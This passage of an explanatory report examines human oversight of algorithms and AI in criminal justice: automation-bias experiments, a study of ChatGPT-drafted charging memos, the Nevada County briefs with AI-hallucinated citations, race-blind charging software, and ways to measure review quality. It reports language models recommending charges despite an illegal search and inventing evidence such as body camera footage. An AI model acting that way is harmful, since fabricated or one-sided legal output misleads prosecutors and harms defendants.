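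Participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that they could recognise only by understanding the reporting rules. A prosecutor's reviewer might likewise notice a wrong date but miss that the evidence does not prove one element of the offence. Beck and colleagues had no group that worked without the supposed AI figures, so participants may have missed some errors because the task was difficult rather than because they deferred to the AI.

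### Crowd workers and experts

Researchers disagree about how far results from crowd workers apply to professionals. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, reviewed experiments on AI that explains its advice. They count nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the studies that found it used crowd workers, on tasks in which they had no stake, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. Two used experts, such as medical students, on tasks unlike their real work. In three studies, experts did something close to their own job, and the evidence of automation bias was much weaker. All four studies that found no bias also used experts on suitable tasks. (The three groups that found bias add up to ten, not nine, so the counts are approximate.)

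Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that crowd workers accept the AI's answer because they want to finish quickly and gain nothing by thinking harder. The bonus in Beck and colleagues' experiment failed, but this is only weak evidence against that explanation because £0.75 for one person in ten is a small incentive. Beck and colleagues think their participants were already trying hard.

The survey also compares studies that differed in more than their participants. Most of those that found automation bias asked for predictions about the future, which are harder to check than, for example, a reading of a medical image. Experts might have deferred just as much on those tasks. Agudo and colleagues used members of the public in their experiment partly because a later paper by Green and Chen had reported that lay people and professionals behave alike. To settle the question, researchers would have to give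 both groups the same cases and the same wrong advice. Few studies test professionals, and only 12 of the 41 entries in Ziadeh and Knoche's survey involved the system's intended expert users.

Field evidence suggests that experts can resist an algorithm's score. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, varied at random which of two equally good models scored each of 19,545 applications to an American university. Admissions officers were hardly more likely to admit an applicant when they saw the more favourable of the two scores. But they also had essays and recommendation letters to read, which participants in laboratory experiments do not have. The judge in the Dane County bail trial, who received a police officer's account as well as the score, was not easily swayed either.

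Laboratory tasks can also make people look better than they would be at work. *Man and machine* points out that participants receive only consistent, relevant facts, while real judges must pick out what matters from police reports, victim statements and clinical notes. In one well-known experiment, lay people predicted reoffending about as well as COMPAS, but the researchers had told them after each case whether they were right. People in later experiments did considerably worse without this feedback, which a sergeant rarely gets after closing a case.

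The biggest difference between these experiments and real case screening may be how often the algorithm is wrong. The advice was wrong in one case out of three in Agudo and colleagues' experiment and in four out of seven in the part that Beck and colleagues analysed. People who see an error every few minutes have good reason to keep checking. If a crime-desk reviewer has hundreds of closures to get through and one in 50 is wrong, they will probably catch a smaller share of errors than the laboratory participants did, even if they are more expert and more motivated than a crowd worker.

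### Recording a judgement before seeing the advice

Agudo and colleagues modelled their experiment on RisCanvi, software that predicts whether prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. Officials see its rating and click to confirm or change it. They reportedly disagree with it only 3.2% of the time, although just 18% of the prisoners it rates as high risk reoffend.

In the first of two experiments, 150 people in Spain judged three criminal cases: a homicide, a threat and a trespass. For each case they read seven witness statements, which either all pointed towards guilt or all pointed towards innocence. A supposed AI gave the right assessment in the first two cases and the wrong one in the third. About half of the participants saw the AI's assessment before giving their own judgement, and the others saw it afterwards. Across the two experiments, wrong assessments made people less accurate, particularly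 when they saw them before judging.

Agudo and colleagues describe two earlier experiments with similar results. In one, Green and Chen asked people to estimate the chance that defendants would miss court or be arrested before trial. The most accurate participants were those who gave an estimate, saw the algorithm's, and then answered again. In the other, Buçinca and colleagues asked people to identify the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a plate of food. When the AI was wrong, people who had answered before seeing its suggestion did better and followed it less, though it still influenced them.

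This remedy has the best evidence that it helps people resist wrong advice, rather than just making them disagree with all advice more often. But the reviewer has to read the whole file before seeing the recommendation, which uses up much of the time the software was meant to save. A force that can spare only 2.4 minutes per report could do this properly for only a fraction of its cases. The remedy also cannot help with reports that a filter holds back.

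### Explanations

Designers can also have software explain its advice, in the hope that people will notice when the reasoning is poor. In the Dutch police experiment, some officers saw the software's reason for choosing a location, for instance that robbers often flee by motorway. The explanation had no significant effect on their trust.

*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) tested a different kind of explanation, a chart of how biased an AI supposedly was against Black or white parole candidates. Forty-eight Americans with no special expertise decided whether to grant parole. Each made 8 decisions alone, 16 with the AI's recommendation, and 32 with both the recommendation and the chart. The researchers counted a decision as correct if the participant denied parole to someone who had in fact reoffended or granted it to someone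 who had not.

The researchers had arranged for the AI to be right exactly half of the time. This makes it possible to work out the two rates that matter from the averages they published:

catch rate = 50% + accuracy − agreement

false override rate = 150% − accuracy − agreement

| | Alone | With AI advice | With advice and bias chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60.2% | 59.4% | 59.8% |
| Agreement with the AI | | 58.9% | 56.6% |
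| Catch rate | | 51% | 53% |
| False override rate | | 32% | 34% |

People who ignored the advice and stayed 60% accurate would have rejected 60% of the wrong recommendations and 40% of the right ones. With the advice, people rejected 51% and 32%, so the advice made them agree more with the AI, whether the AI was right or wrong. With the chart, they rejected slightly more of both kinds, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. If the chart had any effect, it reduced agreement without helping people tell good advice from bad. The researchers had generated the charts at random, so the charts could not have helped anyone spot a wrong recommendation. An explanation based on the real reasons for the advice might do better.

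Daish and colleagues report that the chart made decisions fairer. On average, a participant's accuracy for Black candidates and for white candidates differed by 26.6 percentage points when the participant decided alone, 16.7 with the AI, and 11.1 with the chart. But gaps of this kind shrink as people make more decisions, because chance differences average out. Someone with no bias who is right 60% of the time would show an average gap of about 27 points over 8 decisions, 19 over 16 and 14 over 32. The researchers concluded from a simulation beforehand that the different numbers of questions would not distort the results, but chance alone could produce a fall in the gap as large as the one they found.

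Other experiments give little reason to rely on explanations. In an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, described by Daish and colleagues, explanations made people more willing to accept advice but no more accurate. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) cites several more in which explanations increased acceptance whether or not the advice was correct.

### Warnings and added friction

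Friction means making a step in the decision slower or more noticeable, so that people stop to think. Sargeant and colleagues examine a version in which the software always shows its prediction but adds a yellow flag when the prediction is uncertain. The software measures uncertainty by entropy, which is 0 when the model gives one outcome a 100% chance and 1, its maximum, when the model gives each of two outcomes a 50% chance. If an agency set the threshold at 0.9, the flag would appear whenever the model put the chance of reoffending between about 32% and 68%. The alternative is to hide uncertain predictions so that the person decides without them.

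Their paper is a legal analysis, not an experiment. They prefer the flag under British discrimination law because hiding predictions would give some groups a different and often slower process. Predictions tend to be less certain for groups that are poorly represented in a model's data. They write that it is uncertain whether the flag would improve decisions. It could direct a reviewer's limited time to doubtful cases, but it would not appear where a confident prediction is wrong. Reviewers might then read unflagged cases even less carefully.

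Beck and colleagues tested a design that made extra work only for people who disagreed with the AI, and it reduced both good and bad corrections. They suggest having one person mark suspected errors and another correct them. A sergeant could then question a closure with one click and leave a colleague to write up the reasons. Beck and colleagues have not tested whether this split would increase the share of errors caught, and the sergeant might also question more correct closures.

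## Language models that summarise files and draft charging advice

A reviewer can compare a risk score with the file, but a language model can write the text that the reviewer reads, such as a summary of the police file or a draft memo on whether to charge. Prosecutors already use AI software to manage evidence and support charging decisions (Wroblewski, 2026, *AI in Criminal Justice*). *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Pulvino, Sutton and Naddeo, 2026) describes one product, ProsecutionAI, which produces a first draft of potential charges and is marketed as turning a day of work into an hour.

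### Facts that never reach the summary

A summary in effect filters facts instead of cases. Suppose a shoplifting file contains a security guard's statement, an arrest report and a till receipt for the goods. If the model leaves the receipt out of its memo, nothing prompts the prosecutor to look for it, and they would have to open the file to discover the omission. A false statement that the suspect had no receipt would be easier to catch, because it appears in the memo and a prosecutor who doubts it can look for its source.

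Checking for omissions can use up all the time the software saves. If the file takes an hour to read and the summary takes five minutes, a prosecutor who compares the two spends 65 minutes, five more than without the software. Looking up only the passages that the summary cites is quicker, but it catches false statements and misses omissions.

Software may have written part of the file too. American police departments are beginning to use AI to draft incident reports from body camera audio, according to the Council on Criminal Justice's *Critical Case Studies* (2026). If such a draft omits something the suspect said, a prosecutor who reads every page would still have to play the recording to find it.

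### 144,000 charging memos

In a study published in a Columbia University law journal, Pulvino and colleagues tested what a language model recommends when it drafts the memo. They used 20 real police reports from Buffalo, Seattle and Oklahoma City, all describing arrests for low-level theft or drug offences. They also wrote an altered version of each report with a legal flaw. Eight flaws were minor, such as a small inconsistency. Four were moderate problems with the evidence, and eight were severe enough to undermine the case, such as an unconstitutional search.

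They gave each version about 30 different suspects' names, half typical of Black men and half of white men, and stated the suspect's race. They ran every version through ChatGPT 30 times under each of four prompts, producing about 144,000 memos. Two prompts asked it to assist a prosecutor and two to assist a defence lawyer. Each pair had one short prompt and one that asked for a detailed memo.

Each memo came with a score, and anything above 50 out of 100 favoured charges. Adding up the effects in the study's final statistical model gives these approximate scores:

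| Version of the report | Prosecutor, detailed prompt | Defence, detailed prompt | Prosecutor, short prompt | Defence, short prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80 | 74 | 88 | 85 |
| Minor flaw | 76 | 70 | 85 | 83 |
| Moderate flaw | 74 | 68 | 85 | 83 |
| Severe flaw | 49 | 39 | 60 | 70 |

The changes in the score are more reliable than the scores themselves, because the starting score varies from report to report. Minor and moderate flaws lowered the score by only one to six points. Severe flaws lowered it much more, but with the short prompts the model still favoured charges. The suspect's race changed the score by less than half a point.

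In one altered report, police stopped a man only because he was handing out flyers on a public pavement, then searched him and found one or two grams of crack cocaine. A court would probably exclude that evidence, but the model recommended prosecution, citing the seriousness of the offence and the public interest in prosecuting drug crime. A prosecutor who read only that recommendation would have had little reason to question the stop.

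The memos that mentioned a legal problem had an average score of 45, but 36% of them still recommended prosecution. Pulvino and colleagues searched for legal problems using a short list of words that included "accused" and "footage", which can appear in a memo about a sound case. If they used the same list for this figure, 36% probably overstates how often the model noticed a real defect and recommended charges anyway.

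The defence results are weaker evidence of a lean than they first appear. With those prompts, the model was predicting what the prosecutor would do, so a score of 74 may have been an accurate forecast. No prosecutors scored the same reports, so the study can't show whether the model was harsher than the people who would use it, although many American offices now divert or drop minor cases like these. The severe flaws give the best evidence, since a competent prosecutor should hesitate over an illegal search whatever the office's policy.

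Pulvino and colleagues tested only the model's output, with no human reviewers. They worry that automation bias would lead prosecutors to adopt the model's lean in real decisions. Prosecutors might have noticed at once that the stop was illegal, or missed it because the memo didn't mention it.

The model was GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is now several generations old, so the scores are not a guide to current software. Pulvino and colleagues expect newer models to reason better about law but to have their own biases. They also suggest that a model more sensitive to detail might respond to racial cues that GPT-3.5 missed.

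Andrews and McCants (2026), in *How to Keep AI From Destroying Prosecution*, found different faults in newer chatbots. They describe giving Claude and ChatGPT a news report about shots fired at a deputy's car. One might recommend attempted murder and the other aggravated assault, and both were likely to invent details, such as body camera footage when only a dashboard camera had recorded the scene. The example does not show how often current models make such mistakes.

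### Invented cases in Nevada County

An invented court case should be one of the easiest errors to catch, because anyone can look it up. Prosecutors in Nevada County, California, nevertheless filed six briefs with false or fabricated legal citations between August and November 2025. The fullest account comes from lawyers for one of the defendants, Kyle Kjoller. Santina, White and colleagues (2026), in *Petitioner's Reply in Support of Motion for Sanctions and Proposed Order*, list the errors:

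| Filed in 2025 | Case | Main errors |
|---|---|---|
| 8 August | Turner | Invented quotations attributed to four cases |
| 13 August | McGrath | Twelve authorities cited, only one of them real and accurately cited throughout |
| 4 September | Kjoller | Three cases that do not exist |
| 11 September | Mosley | Nearly the same errors as in McGrath |
| 13 November | McGrath, amended | Several of the original errors remained |
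| 13 November | Mosley, amended | The same errors as in the amended McGrath brief |

The lawyers are asking the court to punish the office, so they have an interest in how the events are portrayed. But the office conceded in February 2026 that it had committed sanctionable misconduct and that the citations bore "all the markings" of AI hallucinations, or material made up by a model.

Deputy district attorney Amelia Vogt wrote the Turner brief and her colleague Madison Maxwell wrote the other five. All six bear the name of the elected district attorney, Jesse Wilson. In the Kjoller case, where the defendant was asking for release from jail, Maxwell verified under penalty of perjury that she had read the brief and that its contents were true. The reference numbers for the three non-existent cases in that brief belonged to real cases about other matters, including whether a butter knife is a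 deadly weapon.

The office had several chances to catch the errors. A judge raised the Turner citations with Lydia Stuart, the office's second-in-command, on 28 August. Stuart later told the appeal court that the office had immediately warned staff not to rely on AI and that supervisors had told them to check past filings. Maxwell filed the Kjoller brief a week later. In November the office amended the McGrath and Mosley briefs after complaints about them, and Stuart told the court that the office had corrected the errors. According to Santina and colleagues, it did not correct them all until January.

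The office found none of the errors. The judge found those in Turner, and defence lawyers found those in the other five briefs. Defence lawyers had a strong reason to look up every case cited against their client. But if a prosecutor closes a case because an AI memo overlooked a witness, no opposing lawyer is there to check the memo.

Signatures and warnings did not prevent the errors in these six briefs. Estimating how often the office's reviews failed would also require knowing how many briefs its lawyers drafted with AI. The office says it reviewed 18 months of filings and found only minor citation problems. Santina and colleagues object that it hasn't explained how it did that review.

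The appeal court twice refused to impose sanctions and gave no reasons. In January 2026 the California Supreme Court unanimously ordered the appeal court to make the office explain why it should not be sanctioned, according to Jenner & Block's *California Courts Send Clear Message*. In August the appeal court appointed a judge to consider the matter, as Johnson (2026) reports in *AI led to mistakes in Nevada County criminal cases*. Civil Rights Corps, which represents Kjoller, says in *Holding Prosecutors Accountable for Using Erroneous Legal Citations* only that the court announced that it intended to appoint a referee to take evidence.

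That inquiry will have to weigh conflicting accounts. Maxwell, who no longer works for the office, said in a sworn declaration that Stuart had urged prosecutors to use AI without any policy or training on using it responsibly. She also said that junior lawyers had little supervision and that Stuart refused to let her report the mistakes immediately. The office did not immediately respond to Johnson's questions about these claims.

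### Offices that say humans remain in control

KSL's *Salt Lake County prosecutors using AI to review evidence* describes how the district attorney's office in Salt Lake County, Utah, uses AI for legal research and to search body camera footage. District Attorney Sim Gill says the office is not surrendering its judgement to technology. He says prosecutors must read the legal sources themselves, and that the office does not use AI to write court motions or make substantive legal decisions.

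Gill offers these rules and a description of how the work is done as proof of human control. The ban on AI-written motions directly addresses the problem in Nevada County, if staff follow it. But Nevada County's leaders had told staff not to rely on AI a week before the Kjoller brief. A rule is better evidence of human control when the office can show what its lawyers did, for example with a record of which sources they opened before filing.

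Video is harder to check than a legal citation. Gill gives the example of five officers who each record a 45-minute call, leaving prosecutors with nearly four hours of footage. The software produces a transcript and flags the moments that seem relevant, which a prosecutor then watches. If it flags 20 minutes, the prosecutor can judge them properly and still never see the other 205. This may be a sensible use of time, since few prosecutors could watch everything, but human control covers only the footage that someone watches.

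### Race-blind charging

California requires prosecutors to make two charging decisions in many cases, an initial one based on a police narrative with the suspect's race hidden and a final one based on the full file. Section 741 of the state's Penal Code requires the office to document any change between the two, in either direction, and the explanation for it.

Software usually does the masking. In *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit*, Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood (2026) studied bc2, a program they had built, which 29 of the state's 58 counties reported using. It converts a police report to text, finds the narrative and uses a language model, GPT-4.1, to replace names, descriptions and other clues with labels such as "[Victim 3]". Each removal leaves a visible mark, unlike an omission from a summary, and the prosecutor later sees the original.

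Walia and colleagues tested the masking on 1,067 long police reports from across the United States. A more capable model searched the masked text for anything bc2 had missed, and the researchers used a sample of human checks to correct that model's mistakes. About 3.3% of narratives still contained something that California requires offices to remove, or 6.7% when counting locations, which bc2 also masks. The program's original instructions had left such clues in 30% of narratives, including abbreviations such as "B/M" for a Black man. The 6.7% may be slightly too low, because the researchers used the same reports to find and fix the errors.

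They also tested whether software could still guess the suspect's race. Their measure is the chance that a model ranks the two correctly when given one white and one non-white suspect from the same county, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss:

| Information available | Chance of ranking correctly |
|---|---|
| Full narrative | 0.82 |
| After removing what California requires | 0.70 |
| After removing everything bc2 targets | 0.63 |
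| Only basic facts, such as the alleged offence | 0.53 |

California's rules therefore leave much information about race in the narrative, some of it in the locations. The test used a statistical model, and an experienced local prosecutor might guess race better or worse than the model did.

Prosecutors' offices used bc2 for at least 119,030 race-blind reviews in 2025. In the sixteen offices that recorded incomplete reviews, prosecutors were unable to complete about 8,000. In nearly half of these, the prosecutor already knew about the case or had seen identifying information.

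San Luis Obispo County reported three such failures in 10,737 cases. The other 15 offices together reported them in about 13% of cases. At that rate, San Luis Obispo would have reported roughly 1,400. Its prosecutors may have had a better way of keeping the blind reviewer away from the case. They may also have clicked through reviews that prosecutors elsewhere would have reported as impossible. Finding out would require examining how the office assigned and recorded its cases.

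Nevada County also used bc2, and completed 2,321 race-blind reviews in the year it filed the faulty briefs. The office should therefore have a record of how its prosecutors' charging decisions changed between the masked narrative and the full file. It had no similar record for its briefs, and Maxwell and the supervisors later had to reconstruct what had gone wrong.

Walia and colleagues asked offices for charging decisions and the reasons for any changes, which the law requires offices to make available to researchers. But their paper is about the masking and does not report how often decisions changed. They have also finished a randomised trial of whether race-blind charging affects decisions, but the paper does not give the results.

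### What two recorded decisions make visible

An office could use the same method for AI drafts. A prosecutor would read the evidence and record a decision, then open the AI memo and record a final decision, with a reason for any change. Suppose the final decision matches the memo in 940 of 1,000 cases in each of two offices. A record of final decisions alone would make the offices look identical, but the earlier decisions could be very different:

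| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecutor and memo agreed from the start | 850 | 940 |
| They disagreed, and the prosecutor switched to the memo's advice | 90 | 0 |
| They disagreed, and the prosecutor kept the original decision | 60 | 60 |
| Final agreement with the memo | 940 | 940 |

Prosecutors in Office A gave way in 90 of 150 disagreements, while those in Office B never did. Neither pattern is necessarily better. The memos in Office A may have included evidence that prosecutors had overlooked, and prosecutors in Office B may have been stubborn. The written reasons help when they are specific enough for a supervisor to check against the file, such as "the memo identified a second witness" rather than "on reflection, I agree".

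Deciding first also helps people resist wrong advice, as it did in the laboratory experiments, but it uses up much of the time the software saves. An office could therefore use the method on only a random share of cases. A busy prosecutor might also enter a careless first decision, knowing the memo was coming.

Race-blind charging shows deference less directly, because the prosecutor receives the full file between the two decisions rather than a recommendation. A change from "do not charge" to "charge" may reflect a witness statement that was missing from the police narrative. An unchanged decision is also ambiguous, because the prosecutor may have studied the full file and found nothing new, or may never have opened it.

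### The argument that accuracy is not the main issue

Andrews and McCants argue that concern about language models' mistakes, which better models would reduce, distracts from a deeper danger. A charge is an exercise of state power, and the institution that brings it must be able to explain which facts and rules led to it. They argue that a language model produces text that resembles legal reasoning without applying the law or leaving a record of what governed its conclusion. An office that relied on one could therefore reach the right decision and be unable to justify it.

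Andrews and McCants would allow AI in prosecution on four conditions. The output must follow the institution's own definitions and rules. The same facts and rules must always produce the same result. Prosecutors must be able to reconstruct how the system reached that result, and the office must revise the rules when cases or prosecutors reveal a fault. A points table could meet all four conditions, but an ordinary chatbot would struggle to meet the first three.

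The best reply is that human charging decisions often fail the same test. Andrews and McCants grant that a criminal complaint doesn't include the prosecutor's reasoning. Pulvino and colleagues, who also worry about opaque AI, cite legal scholars who call prosecutors' decision-making a "black box" because the law requires them to disclose so little of it. Two prosecutors can read the same file and choose different charges, and nobody usually asks either to show that the result was repeatable. If a decision were illegitimate whenever outsiders couldn't inspect the reasoning, much of ordinary prosecution would be illegitimate too.

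A system can also be repeatable without being accurate. One that always overlooks illegal searches would give the same answer every time, and its records might show exactly how it reached that answer. That would be little help to a person it wrongly recommended charging until somebody used the records to correct the error.

But the reply does not answer the whole argument. A supervisor can ask a prosecutor why they charged someone, and a prosecutor who worked through the evidence can usually answer, even if they wrote nothing down. A prosecutor who only edited a model's draft may have no reasons of their own to give. In the declaration Johnson reports, Maxwell said she still could not be certain which of the errors in the briefs were her own.

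## How to measure whether a review is real

An agency usually knows how often its reviewers disagree with the algorithm, because the system stores both decisions. It rarely knows which outputs were wrong, and without that it can't tell a careful reviewer from a careless one. It can find out by planting errors, by sampling, or by having someone else decide the same cases. The worked examples below use invented figures.

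### Why the override rate fails

Suppose an algorithm is wrong in 80 of 1,000 cases, and two reviewers each go through all 1,000 and override 50:

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs changed, out of 80 | 45 | 4 |
| Right outputs changed, out of 920 | 5 | 46 |
| Override rate | 5% | 5% |
| Catch rate | 56% | 5% |
| False override rate | 0.5% | 5% |
| Errors left after the review | 40 | 122 |

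Reviewer A halves the number of errors. Reviewer B, who picks cases to override at random, would have done less harm by approving everything. A measure that separates them is

discrimination = catch rate − false override rate

which is about 0.56 for A and 0 for B. A reviewer who approves every output also scores 0, and so does one who overrides every output. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, approach oversight in a similar way through signal detection theory, which separates the ability to recognise an error from the readiness to call something an error. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) adopts a definition with the same core: people rely on AI appropriately if they can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference.

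Discrimination can still flatter a reviewer, because right outputs usually far outnumber wrong ones. Someone who catches 60% of the errors and overrides 10% of the right outputs scores 0.5. In the example, that person would correct 48 errors and create 92 new ones. Review reduces the total number of errors only if

catch rate ÷ false override rate > right outputs ÷ wrong outputs

The right-hand side is 920 ÷ 80, or 11.5, and this reviewer's ratio is only 6. But if a wrong closure does five times as much harm as an unnecessary investigation, the required ratio falls to 2.3 and the review is worth having. An office should therefore publish the two rates as well as the difference between them.

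The override rate has one good use, which is to warn that a review may be perfunctory. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on software testing, argues that an operator who never overrides a machine with a known error rate above zero is not reviewing. That conclusion is fair if the reviewer has seen 1,000 cases with 80 errors, but not if they have seen 200 cases from an algorithm that errs once in 1,000.

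Managers can also raise or lower the override rate. Polish employment offices used an algorithm between 2014 and 2019 to sort job seekers into three groups, and advisers had the authority to override it. Some local managers discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from above, according to *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor. A low override rate in those offices would have reflected the managers' orders. A manager who wanted a higher rate could set a quota, and staff would probably fill it with whichever cases were least trouble.

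### Deciding which outputs were wrong

Measuring the catch rate requires a list of wrong outputs, which is hard to compile because of selective labels. Several methods work around this problem, but they don't all rely on the same definition of "wrong".

A second person can catch some factual errors in minutes by comparing the form with the case file, without investigating anything. For example, if the form records no camera footage but the file contains a video, the score is wrong. This check finds mistakes in the algorithm's inputs, but not cases that the algorithm underrated despite correct inputs.

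For those cases, experienced staff can read the whole file and apply the force's written criteria. They should not see the algorithm's output or the original decision. Two people read each file separately, and a third settles any disagreements. They judge whether the case deserved to go forward, not whether police would have solved it, since many cases that deserve an investigation stay unsolved. Only an investigation can show whether a case would have been solved. Kent Police investigated a random selection of assaults regardless of its tool's recommendations, but few offices can do that for more than a handful of cases.

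An office can also log errors discovered later, through a victim's complaint or new evidence. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes a similar record for AI companies, covering whether a person reviewed each output, what defects it had, and whether they were found during the review or afterwards. If reviewers caught 12 wrong closures in a year and another 8 surfaced later, they caught 60% of the known errors. The true figure is probably lower, because the calculation leaves out errors that nobody discovered.

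### Seeded cases

A seeded case is a test case with a known right answer, placed among real ones. The office attaches a wrong output to it and records whether the reviewer changes it:

catch rate = seeded errors changed ÷ seeded errors shown

If reviewers change 30 of 60 seeded wrong outputs, the catch rate is 50%. The margin of error at 95% confidence is 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 60), or about 13 percentage points, so the true rate is probably between 37% and 63%. The office also needs seeded cases with correct outputs, because a reviewer who overrode everything would have a catch rate of 100%. If reviewers override 3 of 60 correct outputs, the false override rate is 5%, and discrimination, the catch rate minus the false override rate, is 0.45.

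Airports have long used this method. Software called threat image projection inserts X-ray pictures of guns, knives and bombs into the images of passengers' bags, typically in 1% to 4% of them. Screeners press a button when they see something suspicious, and the system immediately shows whether it was a test. *Threat Image Projection*, by the US Transportation Security Administration, describes these tests as a daily routine. EU rules require extra training for screeners who score below a threshold.

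Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared the scores with almost 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who did better on the projected images also did better on the covert tests, which is good evidence that seeded tests measure a real skill. But they found only 79% of the covert items, a lower rate than for the projected images. An office should expect its reviewers to catch fewer real errors than seeded ones.

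The share of planted errors that reviewers catch depends largely on which errors are planted. An office could reach 90% by planting only closures in which the report names the suspect. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), an experiment on people checking the work of AI programming tools, used tasks with a blatant defect, a silent defect or no defect, and a crime desk could do the same. For a silent error, the office could take a real burglary that a detective solved through a witness mentioned once in the first report, change the names, dates and addresses, and label it for closure. Because the case was solved, the right answer doesn't rest only on the test designer's opinion.

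Reviewers may learn to recognise the tests. Buser and colleagues cite an earlier study in which screeners thought about a third of the projected images looked unrealistic. At the airport Buser and colleagues studied, the average score rose over the four years, but the researchers could not tell whether screeners had improved or had become familiar with the images. On a crime desk, reviewers could recognise a test case because the victim appears in no other database or the reference number is out of sequence.

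One check is to ask reviewers at the end of each month which cases they thought were tests. Suppose they name 20 of the 60 seeded errors as tests and caught 18 of those, but caught only 12 of the other 40. The overall catch rate is 50%, but the 30% rate for the errors they didn't name is a better guide to ordinary work. That rate may be slightly too low, because a reviewer who has found an error is more likely to decide afterwards that it was a test.

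Seeding also changes the behaviour it measures. People are worse at spotting things that rarely occur, and planted errors make errors less rare. This helps reviewers spot errors while the seeding lasts, which is partly why airports use it. An office that seeds for one month before an inspection would learn little about how its reviewers perform in the other eleven. Buser and colleagues mention that a screener who learns that a suspicious bag was not a test may wrongly assume it is safe. A case reviewer could make the same mistake.

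Someone must intercept each seeded case with an invented victim before a detective acts on it, delete it from crime statistics, and make sure it never turns up in a check on a real person. Attaching a wrong recommendation to a live case is much harder to defend, since a real victim loses an investigation if the reviewer misses the error and the safety net fails. Staff should know that tests occur, but not which cases are tests. *Human review*, part of the audit toolkit from the ICO, Britain's data regulator, lists "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information as an option for checking that reviewers' input is meaningful.

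Managers will be tempted to rank staff by their scores. At the airport, about 100 tests per screener gave a reliability of 0.7 while the tests were hard enough, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people. Reaching 0.8, the level that Buser and colleagues recommend before a score has consequences for someone, took 214 tests on average, and reaching 0.9 took 481. They found that a standard formula, called Spearman–Brown, described the relationship well:

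new reliability = k × old reliability ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × old reliability)

where k is the new number of tests divided by the old. If four reviewers share 60 seeded errors, each gets 15, so k is 0.15 and the reliability falls from 0.7 to about 0.26. Nearly three-quarters of the variation between the four would be luck, assuming that they differ about as much as the screeners did. Sixty tests can describe an office, but they are no basis for disciplining anyone.

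### Sampling the cases that the algorithm holds back

Seeded cases can't reveal what a filter loses, because the reviewer never sees the cases it holds back. For that, the office has to draw a random sample of screened-out cases and give each one a full human review:

estimated viable cases lost = (viable cases in the sample ÷ sample size) × number of cases held back

Suppose a filter holds back 7,000 reports, staff read 300 of them, and 9 turn out to be viable. At that 3% rate, about 210 of the 7,000 would be viable. The 95% interval runs from roughly 1.4% to 5.6%, so the filter has probably held back between 100 and 390 viable cases.

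Lawyers call this an elusion test. In American civil cases, each side must hand over relevant documents, often from a collection of millions, and software selects which ones people read. *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, by Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, defines elusion as the share of discarded documents that were relevant. Courts sometimes require the test. In a dispute between the companies Deal Genius and O2COOL, a January 2023 order required Deal Genius to review a sample of the documents that some of O2COOL's search queries had not matched, according to a later ruling published by FindLaw.

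Ahmadia and colleagues warn against reading 3% elusion as 97% success, because elusion is a share of the discarded documents, while success is a share of all the relevant ones. In the earlier example of 10,000 reports, the filter passed 800 viable cases and lost an estimated 210, so its estimated sensitivity is 800 ÷ (800 + 210), or 79%. The interval for the lost cases puts sensitivity between about 67% and 89%. A force that announced "only 3% of closures were wrong" would be accurate but would leave out that the filter lost an estimated one in five viable cases.

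Reviewers can also wrongly reject viable cases. *There is no one size fits all sample size*, from ACEDS, a professional body for specialists in electronic evidence, describes elusion testing as joining or even displacing older validation methods. But ACEDS cautions that sampling only the discarded pile can make a review look more complete than it was. If the reviewers in the example kept 720 of the 800 viable cases that reached them, counting only the 210 in the discarded pile as missed would suggest that the process kept 77% of viable cases. Including the 80 that the reviewers wrongly rejected lowers the figure to 71%. A second sample, drawn from the reviewers' rejections, would detect those errors.

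Checking the passed cases, however thoroughly, can't replace the sample. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) prove this with a short argument in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*. Two police forces could pass identical reports even if none of the 7,000 held-back reports is viable in one force and all of them are in the other. An auditor who reads only the passed reports would get the same evidence from both. Any upper limit the auditor puts on the number of viable reports lost must hold for both forces, so it can't be lower than 7,000.

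A small sample that finds nothing proves little, and Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, warns that it can give a misleading impression of perfection. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari give the exact upper limit at 95% confidence when a sample of n cases contains no viable ones:

highest plausible share = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If the office reads 300 reports and finds no lost ones, the filter could still have lost up to 1% of the 7,000, or about 70. If it reads only 30, the limit is 9.5%, or about 665. To show that the filter lost fewer than 20, the office would need to read about 1,000 reports and find none. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) makes a similar point about legal work: a sample of 2,400 may reveal a major failure, but even a sample that large can't guarantee success.

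Both calculations assume that the readers always recognise a viable case. If they recognise only 80% of viable cases, the 3% should be 3.75%. The readers may also mistake hopeless cases for viable ones. If they did this with 1% of hopeless cases, they would add about three false positives to the nine viable cases in a sample of 300.

If the office reads the 300 reports, finds that the filter mishandles cases with witnesses and changes the filter, it must test the new version on a fresh sample, because it built that version to fit the first 300. Ahmadia and colleagues recommend writing a short plan before the review begins, stating how the team will draw the sample, who will read it and what result would require action. Such a plan makes it harder to cheat by narrowing the definition of "viable" after seeing the results, or by leaving whole categories of crime out of the sample.

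### A second reviewer who doesn't see the output

In a blind second review, another person decides the same case from the same file, without the algorithm's output or the first reviewer's decision. The office then compares how often each agrees with the algorithm:

influence of the output = agreement of reviewers who saw it − agreement of reviewers who didn't

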